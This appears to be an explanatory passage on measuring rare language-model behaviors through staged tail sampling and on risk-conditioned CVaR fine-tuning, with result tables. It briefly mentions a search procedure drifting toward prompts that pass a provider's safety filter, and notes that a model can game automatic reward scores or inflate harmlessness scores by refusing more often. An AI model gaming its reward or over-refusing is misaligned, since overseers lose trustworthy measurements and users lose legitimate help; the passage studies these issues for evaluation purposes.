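Instead of extending a line beyond the data, a tester can steer the sampling toward the tail and keep track of how rare the sampled cases are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for models that they can only query, without seeing the probabilities behind the responses. They studied responses that run on for a very long time, usually at least 20,000 tokens, and responses that repeat themselves endlessly. Both waste computing power. For response length, the method goes as follows:

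1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed rule based on a small open model, the surrogate, turns them into a prompt of 40 tokens.
2. Send 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and record the length of each response.
3. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of these lengths is the next level.
4. Change the numbers behind these prompts slightly at random, following a rule that preserves the original distribution. Keep a new prompt if its response also reaches the level, and otherwise reuse the old one. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
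5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target length.
6. Multiply the share in the last round by 0.1 for every level passed.

For the open model Qwen3-14B, the levels in one test were 330 and 562 tokens. Of the responses that reached 562 tokens, 39.4% went on to 20,000, so the estimated chance of a response that long is 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.394, or about 0.4%. This estimate took 2,800 prompts. The advantage over plain sampling grows as the behavior gets rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the estimated chance of a response of at least 6,000 tokens was 0.023%. The method used 3,700 prompts, and a plain sample of that size would contain about one such response.

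The method doesn't assume a shape for the tail, but it needs a graded score so it can move up through intermediate levels. If a behavior is simply present or absent, a tester would first have to find a way to measure how close a response came to it.

The larger assumption is the distribution of prompts, which are strings of tokens that the rule produces, not messages that users have typed. Eshra and colleagues stress that their probabilities allow comparisons between models and don't estimate how often the behavior happens in real use. Even the comparisons depend on the surrogate. With the same surrogate for all ten open models, the chance of a 20,000-token response ranged from 0.13% to 100%. Nemotron-Nano-9B's chance was 0.9% with this common surrogate and 54.5% when the model served as its own.

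In four settings, the researchers also estimated the probability by plain sampling. The average of five runs of the method fell inside the 95% confidence interval in all four. They say the method remains unchecked for much smaller probabilities. It can also be biased if many responses have the same length, because the cut between levels then falls among tied responses.

Commercial models caused further complications. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts, so the estimate describes the model and its filter together. The blocked share fell to about 30% by the last level because the procedure favored prompts that got through. Nearly all the longest GPT-5.4 responses contained no visible text because hidden reasoning had used up the whole allowance. The open models always picked the most probable token, but the commercial models ran with their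 usual random sampling, so their probabilities reflect randomness in both the prompt and the response.

### Training on the worst responses

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the language model to maximize its average reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. A model can earn a high average reward even if it occasionally writes harmful responses, because many good ones offset them.

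In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues proposed risk-averse RLHF, which maximizes the CVaR of the penalized reward instead of its average. The CVaR at level α is the average of the lowest fraction α of rewards. Their algorithm samples responses, ranks them by reward and learns from the lowest ones. The developer has to choose α before training, and a different α requires training another model.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input. They use the cut-off formula from the section on tail training, turned around for rewards, so the CVaR of a reward G is the highest value over all cut-offs q of

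q − E[max(q − G, 0)]/α.

The best cut-off depends on the prompt and on α, so a second, small network learns to predict it. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and a random α for each.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the model, set to that α.
3. Compute the penalized reward of each response, and from it the value q − max(q − G, 0)/α, with q from the small network.
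4. Make responses with high values more likely, and adjust the small network so that about a fraction α of the rewards fall below its cut-offs.

Liu and colleagues make the model respond to α by adding five sets of adjustments to some of its weights and mixing the adjustments according to α. This increases the number of parameters by about 1%. Writing the desired α into the prompt worked less well.

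The objective takes the CVaR over the responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. It therefore gives extra weight to a prompt's worst responses but not to the worst prompts. If one prompt in a hundred always gets a harmful answer, that prompt has the same low score at every α and counts for 1% of the total, as it would under average-reward training. Taking the CVaR over the pooled responses to all prompts would give such prompts more weight.

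### Gains in the tail and losses near the average

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters, and the researchers also tested models with 2.8 and 8 billion. The tasks were to avoid harmful answers, continue film reviews in a positive tone and continue texts without toxic language. The table compares the adjustable model with risk-averse RLHF at a fixed α of 0.9, which is close to ordinary training, and at a fixed α of 0.1. Higher scores are better, and all figures are averages over five runs.

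| Task | Responses averaged | Fixed α = 0.9 | Fixed α = 0.1 | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | Worst 20% | 5.57 | 8.48 | 8.54 |
| | Worst 80% | 8.74 | 9.14 | 9.19 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 20% | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 20% | −0.292 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| | Worst 80% | −0.094 | −0.086 | −0.083 |

Training on the worst tenth greatly improved the worst fifth of responses on all three tasks. Near the average, it lowered the score for film reviews from 0.89 to 0.79 but did slightly better on the other two tasks. In every row, the adjustable model did about as well as the better of the two fixed models, although it had never trained at an α of exactly 0.2 or 0.8.

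The film-review figures are inconsistent. The score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If the worst 20% of responses average 0.29, the worst 80% can average at most (0.2 · 0.29 + 0.6 · 1)/0.8 = 0.82, but the table lists 0.89. The two entries may come from different sets of responses, and the standard deviation across runs is about 0.25. The sizes of the loss near the average and the gain in the tail are therefore uncertain on this task.

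The scores also come from automatic reward and cost models, and a language model can learn to raise its scores from such models without its responses improving. As a check, Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4, compare the responses for safety. It rated the adjustable model about as highly as fixed models trained for the same α, and far above the model before fine-tuning. The harmlessness score doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, so a model could raise it by refusing more often. Liu and colleagues propose having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the lowest scores, but they haven't yet done this.
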